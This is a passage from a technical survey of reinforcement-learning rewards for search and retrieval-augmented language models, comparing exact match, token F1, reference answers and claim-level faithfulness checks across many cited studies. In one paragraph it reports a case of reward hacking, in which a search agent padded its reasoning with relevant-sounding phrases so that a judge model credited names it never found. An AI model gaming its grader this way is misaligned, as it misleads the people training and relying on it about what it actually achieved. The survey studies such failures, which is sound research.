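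A larger group would not help a model that always answers in sentences, but a more lenient binary check might. This failure therefore shows that EM was too strict for the task, not that the reward needed more than two values. Switching to F1 also did little for test results. After training on 152 questions from one benchmark, the model's F1 on other questions from that benchmark rose from 0.119 to 0.123.

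### Why the results conflict

In both detailed comparisons, the reward that gave lower accuracy also resulted in more unanswered questions. That reward was F1 for Xu and colleagues and EM for the small model.

This problem was severe for the small model at the start of training, when 72% to 75% of its attempts produced no valid answer, mostly because they hit the 8,192-token limit. By the end of each run, training with either form of F1 had reduced the share of attempts that hit the limit to about 1%. With EM, the share was still 10%, 14% and 36% for the three seeds.

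The difference persisted in testing. On the four test sets that require several linked facts, 22.8% of attempts by the EM-trained models ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% after training with plain F1 and 5.0% with the minimum. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the EM-trained models were the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for the minimum. These attempts cover different questions for each reward, so the EM-trained models may have finished more of the easy ones. Even so, their lower overall score seems to come mainly from failing to finish.

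Partial credit can reward the small model for finishing, even when its answer is wrong. Under EM, almost any answer it wrote early in training scored zero, the same as an attempt that ran out of space. Under F1, a wrong answer that shared a word with the reference scored above zero. By the same reasoning, F1 should have protected the models of Xu and colleagues, but it did not.

Differences in set-up help explain why EM did well in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Their PPO runs sampled one response per question and compared its reward with a prediction, so there were no groups of responses that could all receive the same reward. Their models were also larger and their training questions easier, which made exact matches more common. None of these differences explains why F1 collapsed, including model size, since *R1-Searcher* favoured F1 at seven billion parameters. The choice of algorithm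 remains a possible cause, because Xu and colleagues report plain F1 only with PPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* does not establish what triggers the collapse, and reports that its own plain F1 runs did not collapse even though they had no safeguard against it.

Both protective measures make a well-formed but entirely wrong answer earn 0.1 more than a missing one. The penalty of Xu and colleagues lowers the reward for a missing answer from 0 to −0.1, while the minimum in *ReSearch* raises the reward for the wrong answer from 0 to 0.1. With the small model at seed 42, the minimum raised the share of valid answers in testing from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact matches rose by only 0.9 points. The share of answer words that appeared in the retrieved passages, a crude indicator of faithfulness, rose from 83.0% to 88.5%.

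This protection has a drawback for reducing hallucination, because when the documents do not contain the answer, a guess earns at least as much as "I don't know" and more than silence.

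## What is wrong with human-written reference answers, and what are they good for?

Exact match and token F1 can only be as good as the reference answers they use. Yin and colleagues object to the cost of references. Other critics point out that references contain errors and go out of date, and that scoring against them rejects correct answers worded differently, rewards lucky guesses and works badly for long answers. Some of these complaints are about the references themselves, and others are only about how a program compares answers with them.

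### What references cost

Yin and colleagues give no figure for the cost of annotation. Reference answers to short factual questions often add almost no cost, because researchers reuse public question sets. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) used 169,615 training questions, of which 90,447 came from HotpotQA, a public set whose questions require linking facts from several Wikipedia articles. Wang, Yang and colleagues took factual questions and their answers from TriviaQA, a public trivia set, for *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

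References can also be a by-product of other work. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from intensive-care records. They derived the correct diagnoses from the standard disease codes in the data, so no doctor had to write answers for the experiment.

A company that trains a model to describe its own financial data usually has neither shortcut. *ListQA* (2026), a set of questions whose answers are lists, illustrates the work of starting from scratch. After two pilot rounds to train the annotators, other people checked each question and answer. The checkers approved 39% without comment, asked for minor corrections to 51% and discarded 10%.

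Dropping references also replaces annotation work with computation. An annotator writes a reference once, and exact match can then score any number of responses with almost no computation. Yin and colleagues instead have a 32-billion-parameter model split every response into claims and check each one. Their 4,000 training questions, with eight responses each, produce 32,000 responses. If these were as long as the untrained Qwen3-8B's test answers, the model had to check roughly 350,000 to 430,000 claims. This is probably still cheaper than paying specialists to write 4,000 financial descriptions. Comparing long answers with references would need a model as judge anyway, so dropping references saves the most for long answers in new domains.

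### Errors and outdated answers

Estimates of how many references are wrong vary widely. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from HotpotQA and three other public sets and discarded 39 (19.5%) because the reference was wrong. Only one person judged each question, so the figure is rough. An audit of 481 finished questions in *ListQA* found errors in eight (1.7%), mostly because the questions were ambiguous. Careful checking can evidently keep the error rate low, but it adds to the cost.

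*CRITIC* (2023) examined 100 HotpotQA cases by hand for each of two methods and attributed 9% and 10% of them to incorrect references. These percentages seem to cover only answers that the scoring rule rejected, because the categories in the paper's table add up to about 100% and none is for accepted answers. The share of incorrect references across all questions is therefore probably lower.

When a question takes several steps to answer, the reference answer can be right even if the reasoning supplied with it has gaps. *ConRAG* (2026) checked the chains of facts that come with the questions in two public datasets. In MuSiQue, 312 of 2,066 questions (15%) had at least one link that no document supported, compared with 95 of 6,785 (1.4%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. The final answer was missing from the documents for only six of the MuSiQue questions. These gaps have little effect on a reward for the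 final answer, but they would make a reward for each step less accurate.

Other references were correct when written but have since gone out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2023 question set that still lists China, instead of India, as the world's most populous country. From five question sets, they selected the questions whose answers change over time and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, the references were out of date for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The shares for the full sets are lower, since many questions have permanent answers. The search pipeline was right in only about 90% of the cases that annotators checked, so some of the apparent ageing is search error.

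Scoring against documents does not solve the problem of outdated reference answers if the documents are outdated too. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts more often than with the old reference answers, by 2.7 percentage points, but with the passages it agreed with the old answers more often, by 12.2 points. A faithfulness reward would reinforce that shift unless the search system retrieved newer documents.

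### Correct answers rejected for their wording

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). In that study, people judged answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries. The last column below assumes that the judges accepted every exact match.

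| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Correct answers that exact match rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, which copies a phrase from a document | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| InstructGPT, shown 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| InstructGPT, shown no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |

The two InstructGPT rows come from the same model, which was about equally accurate in both conditions but learned from the examples to answer briefly. The false-rejection rate of exact match therefore depends heavily on a model's style. The rate should fall during training as the model adopts the expected form, but until then the model mostly learns formatting from the reward.

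Newer models have the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x7B's answers matched the reference exactly on 7.1% of their HotpotQA questions, while a language model that compared those answers with the references accepted 89.0%. Across eight models, the correlation with human judgement was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model. The judge's correlation was only 0.35 on questions about occupations, where many references list several jobs and the judge accepted lists with missing or extra jobs.

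These results are a reason to avoid comparing strings, but not to abandon references. A judge model can recognise a paraphrase, but it reintroduces the verifier errors that exact match avoids. Tamo and colleagues used a compromise in their medical experiments. A small model converts the predicted and recorded diagnoses into vectors, and a prediction counts as correct if the two vectors are similar enough. According to a judge model, 98.0% of the predictions this test accepted were correct, but the test accepted only 58.0% of all correct predictions. It mostly missed synonyms, so training with it still favours a particular vocabulary.

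### Right answers without support

A model can also match the reference by guessing, or from memory, while its documents support something else. Tamo and colleagues measured how often this happens by scoring the model's reasoning against the patient's record. Only 56.6% of the correct diagnoses from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B had strong support in the evidence, compared with 40.2% for GPT-oss-20B. The other correct diagnoses had weak support or reasoning that contradicted the evidence, according to a verifier that also makes mistakes.

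A reward based only on the reference gives all of these answers full marks. Such a reward does not necessarily make reasoning less faithful, since reading the evidence is often the best way to find the answer. In the experiments described below, training on references alone made reasoning somewhat more faithful.

### Long answers have no single right version

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) notes that a correct answer to a request such as "name three cities in Europe" may have nothing in common with the reference answer. Even a list of only 40 acceptable cities allows 9,880 sets of three. Descriptions of a company's finances can vary at least as much, because the writer also chooses which facts to include and in what order.

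*RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reference-based scores agree with human judgments of longer responses. The test had 280 questions, each with a reference answer and two responses that annotators had compared. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, correlated at 0.395 with the annotators' preferences. Splitting the responses into claims and checking each one against the reference raised the correlation to at most 0.521.

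Checking claims against the reference avoids penalising different wording, but it still penalises true details that the reference omits. For long answers, a reference works better as a list of points that a response should cover than as a limit on what it may contain.

### What references catch

The main argument for references is that documents can be wrong or misleading. In the Moutai example, even a response faithful to the documents could mislead a reader about the latest quarter's earnings. A reference taken from the company's quarterly report would expose the problem.

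This only works if the reference comes from an independent source. An annotator who copies an answer from the retrieved article also copies its errors. BoolQ has the same weakness with outdated information. Its answers and passages date from the same time, so comparing them can't show that either is out of date.

References also give training a standard that the verifier did not produce. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a judge model decided how many of the required names a search agent had found. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the judge gave it partial credit for names that were not there. Exact string matching prevented this. The judge also had the correct names, so a reference protects against reward hacking only if the comparison is hard to fool.

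Training does not seem to have taught models to exploit the similarity test that Tamo and colleagues used. When the test accepted an answer, it was right to do so 98.0% of the time for trained models and 97.2% of the time for untrained ones. References also stop a model from earning rewards with empty responses, because these cannot match a reference.

Reference answers can also help locate a failure. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, a program checks whether the reference answer appears in the passages that the agent's searches returned. If it doesn't, the agent probably failed at searching rather than at reading. When the researchers ran this check on the documents marked as supporting in HotpotQA, it missed the answer in 3.61% of cases, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions.

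### Rewarding agreement with both

*EvidenceRL* combines the two kinds of reward. The model reads a patient's record and gives five ranked diagnoses with its reasoning. GRPO then uses the sum of three scores:

- 1 if the output has the required format, otherwise 0;
- the share of the diagnoses that match a recorded one, from 0 to 1;
- twice the grounding score, which runs from 0 to 1.

For the grounding score, a verifier compares the reasoning with one section of the record at a time, along with the patient's main complaint and history. For each section, it calculates the probability that the section supports the reasoning minus the probability that the section contradicts it. The program keeps the result furthest from zero and rescales it, so one strongly supportive section can outweigh several that mildly contradict the reasoning.

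The table compares three models on 1,000 test cases. The first number in each cell is accuracy, measured as the F1 score of the top three diagnoses against the recorded ones. The second is average grounding, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model | Untrained | Grounding only | References only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 / 45.3 | 38.7 / 62.4 | 57.5 / 56.4 | 54.5 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 / 34.3 | 46.3 / 68.9 | 49.7 / 39.4 | 46.8 / 54.0 |
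| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 / 21.5 | 47.9 / 37.6 | 54.2 / 25.8 | 49.3 / 38.0 |

Training on references alone gave the highest accuracy for every model and also improved grounding a little. Adding the grounding reward improved grounding much more but lowered accuracy by three to five points. For the two Gemma models, this drop was more than half of the accuracy they had gained from the references.

The results for grounding without references are less conclusive, because that method did not use GRPO. It trained each model to prefer well-grounded responses over poorly grounded ones, both drawn from a pool written by several models. Llama's accuracy was almost 16 points higher with the combined reward than with this method, but the Gemma models' accuracy was only 0.5 and 1.4 points higher. The combined reward also left Gemma-3-4B considerably less grounded than this method did. The benefit of references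 therefore seems to depend on the model, and Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleaner comparison would train each model only on its own responses.

With the combined reward, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's diagnoses that were correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. These figures come from the same verifier that was used in training. Across five models, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 percentage points when measured with that verifier, and by 1 to 16 points when measured with a different one.

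Tamo and colleagues repeated the experiment with bar exam questions. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had strong support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy went from 57.3% to 60.7%, a change well within the margin of error for a test of 173 questions.

### References made by machines

A language model can also help produce the references. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CANOE, which starts from about 30,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each fact consists of two entities and the relation between them, such as Super Mario, country of origin, Japan. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question around each fact, and the last entity becomes the reference answer. Because the answer exists before the question, nobody has to work it out or check it.

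The 10,000 resulting questions come in four types. Some have a passage that states the answer directly, and others require linking up to four facts. A third type mixes passages from different questions. In the last type, the passage contains a deliberate falsehood, such as a wrong country of origin, and the reference answer repeats it, so a model that answers from memory scores zero.

Exact match works for short answers, but training on them alone damaged longer writing. When asked for full answers, Llama-3-8B began to copy fragments of the passage, and GPT-4o's rating of the quality of those answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5. CANOE therefore has the model write a long answer and then a short one. To score the long answer, CANOE gives the model the question again with the long answer in place of the passage. The long answer scores 1 if the model still gives the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.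 With this addition, the rating rose to 79.7.

This test checks whether the long answer contains the key fact, but not whether the rest is true. "Super Mario comes from Japan and first appeared in 1962" would probably pass, although the date is wrong.

Llama-3-8B's average over the short and long tasks rose from 57.4% to 73.6%, where a short answer counts as right if it contains the reference. Ordinary supervised training on the same 10,000 questions gave an average of 56.4%, so the data alone do not explain the gain. On four question sets with passages from a real search, the improvement was smaller, from 44.8% to 51.7%. The share of long answers with no unsupported statements rose from 58.5% to 64.9% on CLAPNQ, a set of questions that need detailed answers.

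The main benefit of human-written references is that they can show when a document is wrong. CANOE's references come from the same fact as the passage, so they cannot do this. CANOE also uses deliberately false passages, which train the model to follow its documents even when they are wrong. Its references are therefore suitable for teaching faithfulness but not factual correctness.

*RAG-Zeval* uses machine-made rankings instead of answers, and trains a model to evaluate responses rather than write them. Its training data rely on a technique called context-aware decoding. At each word, a language model calculates its scores for possible next words twice, once with the passage and once without. The program combines the two sets of scores as follows before choosing a word:

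(1 + α) × scores with the passage − α × scores without it

At α = 0 the model writes normally, and at α = −1 the passage has no effect. At α = −1.4 the formula favours words that the passage makes less likely. Li and colleagues generate one response at each of these settings and one at −0.5, and assume that responses at higher α are more faithful. This assumption can fail for individual questions, for instance when the model can answer correctly without the passage.

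The evaluator must split each response into claims, judge each claim against the passage and rank the responses by the share of supported claims. It gets the main reward only if the whole order is right. A random guess has a one in six chance of being right with three responses, but only one in 24 with four. Starting with three responses and moving to four worked better than using four throughout, probably because early successes were otherwise too rare to learn from. On the 280 pairs of longer responses, training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's correlation with human preferences from 0.427 to 0.501.

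### Human labels that remain

Methods that need no human-written reference answers can still depend on human work elsewhere.

| Method | What replaces the human reference | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Checks against retrieved documents | A format for financial facts, a dictionary of financial metrics and 4,000 collected questions |
| Wang and colleagues, long answers without a supplied text | Checks against stored search results | TriviaQA's answers, used to select questions |
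| Si and colleagues | Entities from a database | Entries that Wikidata's contributors wrote |
| Li and colleagues, *RAG-Zeval* | Rankings from context-aware decoding | 5,500 questions from Natural Questions with matching passages |

Human-written answers can help select training questions even when the training itself does not use them. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each TriviaQA question from their model and kept only the questions it got right some of the time. They needed the human-written answers to identify these questions of suitable difficulty. This kind of selection also helps to avoid groups of responses that all receive the same reward. A language model then turned the selected questions into open-ended ones, which need no reference answer during training.

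The verifier may also depend on human labels. Tamo and colleagues use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Such models are usually trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled. CTRL-RAG computes its reward from the model's own probabilities but, like some other methods, still needs someone to mark which documents support the answer. The HotpotQA dataset includes these marks, but a company's own documents usually do not.

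## How is a graded reward built by checking each claim against the documents?

Reinforcement Learning with Fine-grained Knowledge Verification (RLFKV), a method from Yin and colleagues, needs no reference answer because it checks each response against the retrieved documents. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, splits the response into atomic claims and marks each one as consistent with the documents or not. A formula then converts the number of inconsistent claims into a reward.

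### Splitting and checking a response

Every claim must fit a four-part template: an entity, a metric, a value and a timestamp. The correct statement in the Moutai example becomes (Kweichow Moutai, basic earnings per share, 70.86 yuan, as of 31 March 2025). The template adds a date to the three-part facts that knowledge graphs store, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The prompt explains the four parts and includes a dictionary of financial metrics for the checker to use.

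The template makes errors easier to find. If the model dates the earnings figure 15 May instead of 31 March, the other three parts still match the document, and the checker only has to detect the wrong date. But the template has no place for causes, such as the one in "profit rose because of strong demand for premium liquor". The checker would probably drop the explanation, so the model could invent explanations without losing any reward.

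The checker gives each claim a verdict of 1 or 0, even when the documents neither support nor contradict the claim.

### From errors to a reward

If w is the number of wrong claims, the reward for faithfulness is

r_faith = exp(−η · min(w, γ))

The decay rate η sets how quickly the reward falls, and γ is the number of errors after which it stops falling. Yin and colleagues do not report the values they used. With η = 0.5 and γ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the reward is 1 for a response with no errors, 0.61 for one error, 0.37 for two, and 0.22 for three or more, so the first error lowers the reward the most.

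Unlike claim precision, this formula counts errors rather than calculating their share of all claims, so one wrong claim lowers the reward by the same amount in a response with 20 claims as in one with five. As noted earlier, such a reward favours responses that make fewer claims.

A second reward, for informativeness, counteracts this. It is 1 if the response contains at least as many claims as the untrained model's response, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of the two. If the untrained model made five claims, responses A to D score as follows.

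| Response | Right claims | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.42 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.39 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| D | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.20 |

Response D is entirely correct and response C is mostly false, but D scores lower at any setting of η and γ. A fully correct response that is too short gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A response of sufficient length gets (1 + its faithfulness reward)/2, which is above 0.5 however many errors the response contains, because the faithfulness reward is an exponential and never reaches zero.

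The rule can also penalise a model for removing a hallucination. If the model deletes the false claim from response B, the remaining four claims are all correct, but the reward falls from 0.80 to 0.5. Replacing the false claim with a true one raises the reward to 1, which is a useful incentive when the documents contain another relevant fact. However, the untrained model's claim count includes its own false claims. If the documents support only four relevant facts and the untrained model invented a fifth, a response that states only the four gets 0.5, and one that also repeats the invented claim gets more.

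### What the training achieved

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one pass over 4,000 questions. They tested both models on BizFinBench and FDD-ANT, a new set of 2,000 items from Ant Group's business that covers stocks, funds and macroeconomic indicators. GPT-4o graded each response as fully correct (100 points), partially correct (60) or seriously wrong (0), and counted its claims. Each cell below gives the average grade, followed by the average number of claims.

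| Model | BizFinBench | FDD-ANT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 80.0 / 11.4 | 80.5 / 6.5 |
| Llama, both rewards | 83.6 / 11.7 | 82.1 / 8.1 |
| Llama, faithfulness reward only | 83.2 / 10.3 | 81.4 / 7.0 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 86.5 / 13.4 | 90.2 / 10.8 |
| Qwen3, both rewards | 89.5 / 13.5 | 93.3 / 12.3 |
| Qwen3, faithfulness reward only | 89.0 / 12.0 | 91.9 / 11.2 |

Training with both rewards raised the grade by 1.6 to 3.6 points. A gain of three points could mean that 7.5% of responses went from partially to fully correct, or that 3% went from seriously wrong to fully correct. The choice of starting model mattered more than the training, since the trained Llama still scored below the untrained Qwen3 on both sets.

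Without the informativeness reward, responses contained 1.1 to 1.5 fewer claims and the grade was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower, so most of the gain in faithfulness came from checking claims. Yin and colleagues conclude that rewarding faithfulness alone may shorten responses, but this happened only on BizFinBench. On FDD-ANT, both models made slightly more claims after training on faithfulness alone than before any training.

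GPT-4o was not used in training, so the models cannot have gained simply by exploiting weaknesses specific to Qwen3-32B. But the two judges may share some weaknesses, and Yin and colleagues do not compare GPT-4o's grades with human grades.

The selection of test questions is unlikely to explain most of the gains. Even if every imperfect response had scored 0, which would make the grades vary most, three of the four gains would be about 2.5 standard errors or more. The smallest, for Llama on FDD-ANT, would be only 1.3. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because there were no repeat runs. In the experiments with a small search agent described earlier, runs with the same exact-match reward but different seeds finished as much as five points apart.

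The evidence that the graded reward beats the binary no-error reward is even weaker. It comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, on one test set, FDD-ANT. Yin and colleagues do not say whether they also averaged the binary reward with the informativeness reward. If they did not, the two runs differed in more than whether the reward was graded or binary.

The smoother reward curve is weak evidence because the two curves are on different scales. The convergence within 2,000 steps is also weak evidence. With two prompts per update, one pass over 4,000 questions takes exactly 2,000 updates, so the curve may have levelled off only near the end of training.

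Of the errors remaining on FDD-ANT, 55% were omitted dates, 28% were wrong dates, and 17% were numerical errors, mainly imprecise rounding. The wrong dates often came from mishandling a relative time expression or converting a fiscal year incorrectly. The share of omitted dates is surprisingly large, because the template makes a claim without a timestamp invalid. The checker may have filled in missing dates from the context, or left incomplete claims out of its list instead of counting them as wrong. These percentages cover only the remaining errors, so they do not show which kinds the training reduced.

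### Attaching the reward to individual statements

A reward can be fine-grained in how it is calculated or in where it is applied. RLFKV checks each claim separately but combines the verdicts into one number per response, so the false claim in response B gets the same +0.39 advantage as the four true ones.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, keep the verdicts separate. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), trains a model that answers from memory and uses the same model to check the answers against Wikipedia. The method therefore rewards factual correctness, not faithfulness to documents the model was given.

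1. The model splits its response into sentences and extracts the factual statements from each one.
2. It compares each statement with retrieved passages and chooses one of five labels: correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" covers statements that the passages cannot settle.
3. A program converts the label into a positive or negative reward, which is larger for statements that matter more to the question.
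4. The program finds the words in the response that match the statement and attaches the reward to the last of them.

Each sentence also gets a reward for informativeness, so that the model does not stop making statements. Training uses PPO, which credits each token with the rewards that come after it. A false statement therefore lowers the credit for its own words and, to some extent, for earlier words, but not for later statements.

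Wen and colleagues tested whether this placement matters by also training models with the rewards added up at the end of each sentence or at the end of the whole response. The table gives the average FactScore on three test sets. FactScore is the share of a response's statements that are true, as judged here by Qwen2.5-72B with Wikipedia as evidence.

| Model | Untrained | One reward per response | Per sentence | Per statement |
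|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

Moving the rewards from the end of the response to the individual statements accounts for more than half of Qwen's total gain and about four fifths of Llama's. The checking procedure was the same in all three versions, so this is good evidence that precise placement helps.

However, part of Qwen's gain may come from greater caution. When asked for biographies, the untrained model responded to 73% of requests. The share fell to 65% with one reward per response and 59% with a reward per statement. Wrong statements per biography fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but correct ones also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5. Llama's results are more encouraging. On HotpotQA questions, it made more correct statements after statement-level training (6.2 instead of 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones (2.1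 instead of 2.4).

### Scoring the steps of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it can contain hallucinations even when the answer does not. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text. On a set of news articles, 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unfaithful sentences. Some of the unfaithful sentences had little to do with the answer. Counting only sentences that mattered to the answer raised the share of chains with no unfaithful sentences to 39%.

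FaithRL uses a verifier called HHEM-2.1 to compare each sentence of reasoning with the source text. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, the answer tokens get +1, and each sentence of reasoning gets +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it is not. Further penalties discourage repetition and padding. FaithRL still needs reference answers to decide whether the final answer is right.

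FaithRL also changes how the group of responses is sampled. When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, the program cuts the response just before it and has the model write a new continuation. Training uses both versions and rewards them differently only from the unfaithful sentence onward. If the original version has reward R and the new one R′, the shared opening gets the average, (R + R′)/2. Relative to this average, the old continuation gets −(R′ − R)/2 and the new one +(R′ − R)/2. For example, with R = −1 and R′ = 1, the opening gets 0, the old continuation −1 and the new one +1.

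The table compares FaithRL with GRPO that rewards only correct answers. Each cell gives the percentage of faithful answers, then accuracy (F1), both averaged over five question sets. Results for the two trained versions are also averaged over five runs.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, answer reward only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
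| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL had the highest accuracy and faithfulness for every model, but it improved faithfulness only slightly when the untrained model was already faithful. The paper reports average gains over the best competing method of 7.29 points for accuracy and 1.73 for faithfulness. Comparing FaithRL with the best competitor for each model in the paper's results table gives smaller average gains, of about 4.4 and 1.3 points.

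Rewarding only the answer made both Qwen3 models' answers less faithful. It made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so. In the medical experiments of Tamo and colleagues, training on reference answers alone made reasoning slightly more faithful. How an answer-only reward affects faithfulness therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

With FaithRL, the share of unfaithful sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning on the news questions fell from 21% to 8% when its answer was correct, and from 41% to 14% when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B judged which sentences were unfaithful, so these figures do not rely on the verifier used in training.

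The sentence rewards may not be the main reason for the improvement. Without the resampling, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, barely more often than before training and ten percentage points less often than with GRPO alone. Nie and colleagues did not test resampling without sentence rewards, so it is unknown how much those rewards contribute separately.

*Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that is also called FaithRL. It calculates one advantage for the whole response and then weakens it for some steps. If the advantage is positive, steps that the evidence supports get all of it, while unsupported steps get only a fraction and so are still reinforced, but less strongly. If it is negative, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get a reduced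 one. Compared with earlier reinforcement-learning methods, this FaithRL lowered the rate of wrong answers by an average of 4.7 points and raised the rate of correct ones by 1.6. Its reward also treats refusals differently from wrong answers, which may account for part of the gain.

### A learned judge of reasoning and search

In *ProRAG*, Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026) score the steps a model takes as it reasons and searches for documents. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked examples so that it would write its reasoning, search queries and interim answers as separate steps. They then trained a second model to score those steps.

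To get training data for the scorer, the researchers had the fine-tuned model generate many different continuations for 728 questions. GPT-4o compared pairs of steps that followed the same earlier text and chose the more logical one. On a sample of 50 pairs, people agreed with 96% of its choices. The researchers trained the scorer on 8,255 such pairs to give the chosen step a higher score. They then selected good steps from responses with correct answers and fine-tuned the main model on them.

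The last stage is reinforcement learning with two advantages. One comes from the final answer's token F1 against a reference, and the other from the score of the individual step. Both also include a small bonus for correct format. The tokens of each step get

A = A_answer + β · A_step

With β = 0.3, the average F1 on five question sets was 49.2, compared with 46.7 for *Search-R1*. However, *Search-R1* did better on HotpotQA, with 54.6 against 52.8.

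ProRAG also had extra fine-tuning, so varying β gives a better estimate of what the step scores contribute. Average F1 was 46.7 at β = 0, where only the answer counts, rose to 49.2 at β = 0.3, and fell to 46.8 at β = 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the scorer's errors, which matter more as its weight increases. They appear to have chosen β using the test results, which would make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is.

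The paper presents ProRAG as a remedy for "process hallucinations", in which a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning or redundant searches. But its main tests measure only whether the final answer is right. They show that step scores can improve the accuracy of final answers, but they don't show that the reasoning agrees better with the documents.

### Why rewarding good searches has given mixed results

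An answer cannot be both correct and supported by the documents if the search never finds the relevant facts, so it seems sensible to reward useful searches. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this reward. A wrong answer in the correct format normally earned 0.2 with the smaller model and 0.4 with the larger one. It earned another 0.1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved passages. The table gives the average exact-match score on seven question sets.

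| Model and algorithm | Without search bonus | With search bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered the score in three of the four comparisons, and larger bonuses did more harm. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewarding the final answer already encourages good search queries. The bonus may also be badly designed, since it goes only to responses where the model retrieved the answer but still got the question wrong. Because it is added to the reward for the whole response, it reinforces the misreading along with the successful search.

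Methods that credit each step separately have not been consistently better either. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared three of them with an exact-match reward for the final answer, using the same code and training questions. The answer-only reward had the highest average accuracy in three of the five combinations of model and search format. IGPO, one of the three step-level methods, rewards each search for raising the model's probability of the reference answer. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 49.1% against 49.5% for the answer-only reward, but with an older base model it scored 29.7% against 45.5%.

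The step-level rewards also changed how the models searched. A method called GiGPO raised the share of relevant documents found per search from 40% to 50% by improving the queries, but its model searched only 1.7 times per question on average. The model trained with IGPO searched three times per question, and 40% of what it retrieved overlapped with earlier results, compared with 4% under the answer-only reward.

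Gaps in the document collection mattered more than the choice of method. The widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The model trained with the answer-only reward still got 1,697 of these questions right at least once, probably by guessing or from memory, and was rewarded for it. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six points. ProRAG's experiments also used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so similar gaps may have affected its comparison with *Search-R1*.

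In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether it matters where the credit for a search goes. They generated 14,000 questions from a database of facts and recorded which passages each question required, so they could measure how much new evidence each search found. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using token F1 as the reward for the answer. In one version, they added the credit for new evidence to the reward for the whole response. In another, they gave it only to the words of the query that found the evidence, after comparing that search with the corresponding searches in other responses to the same question.

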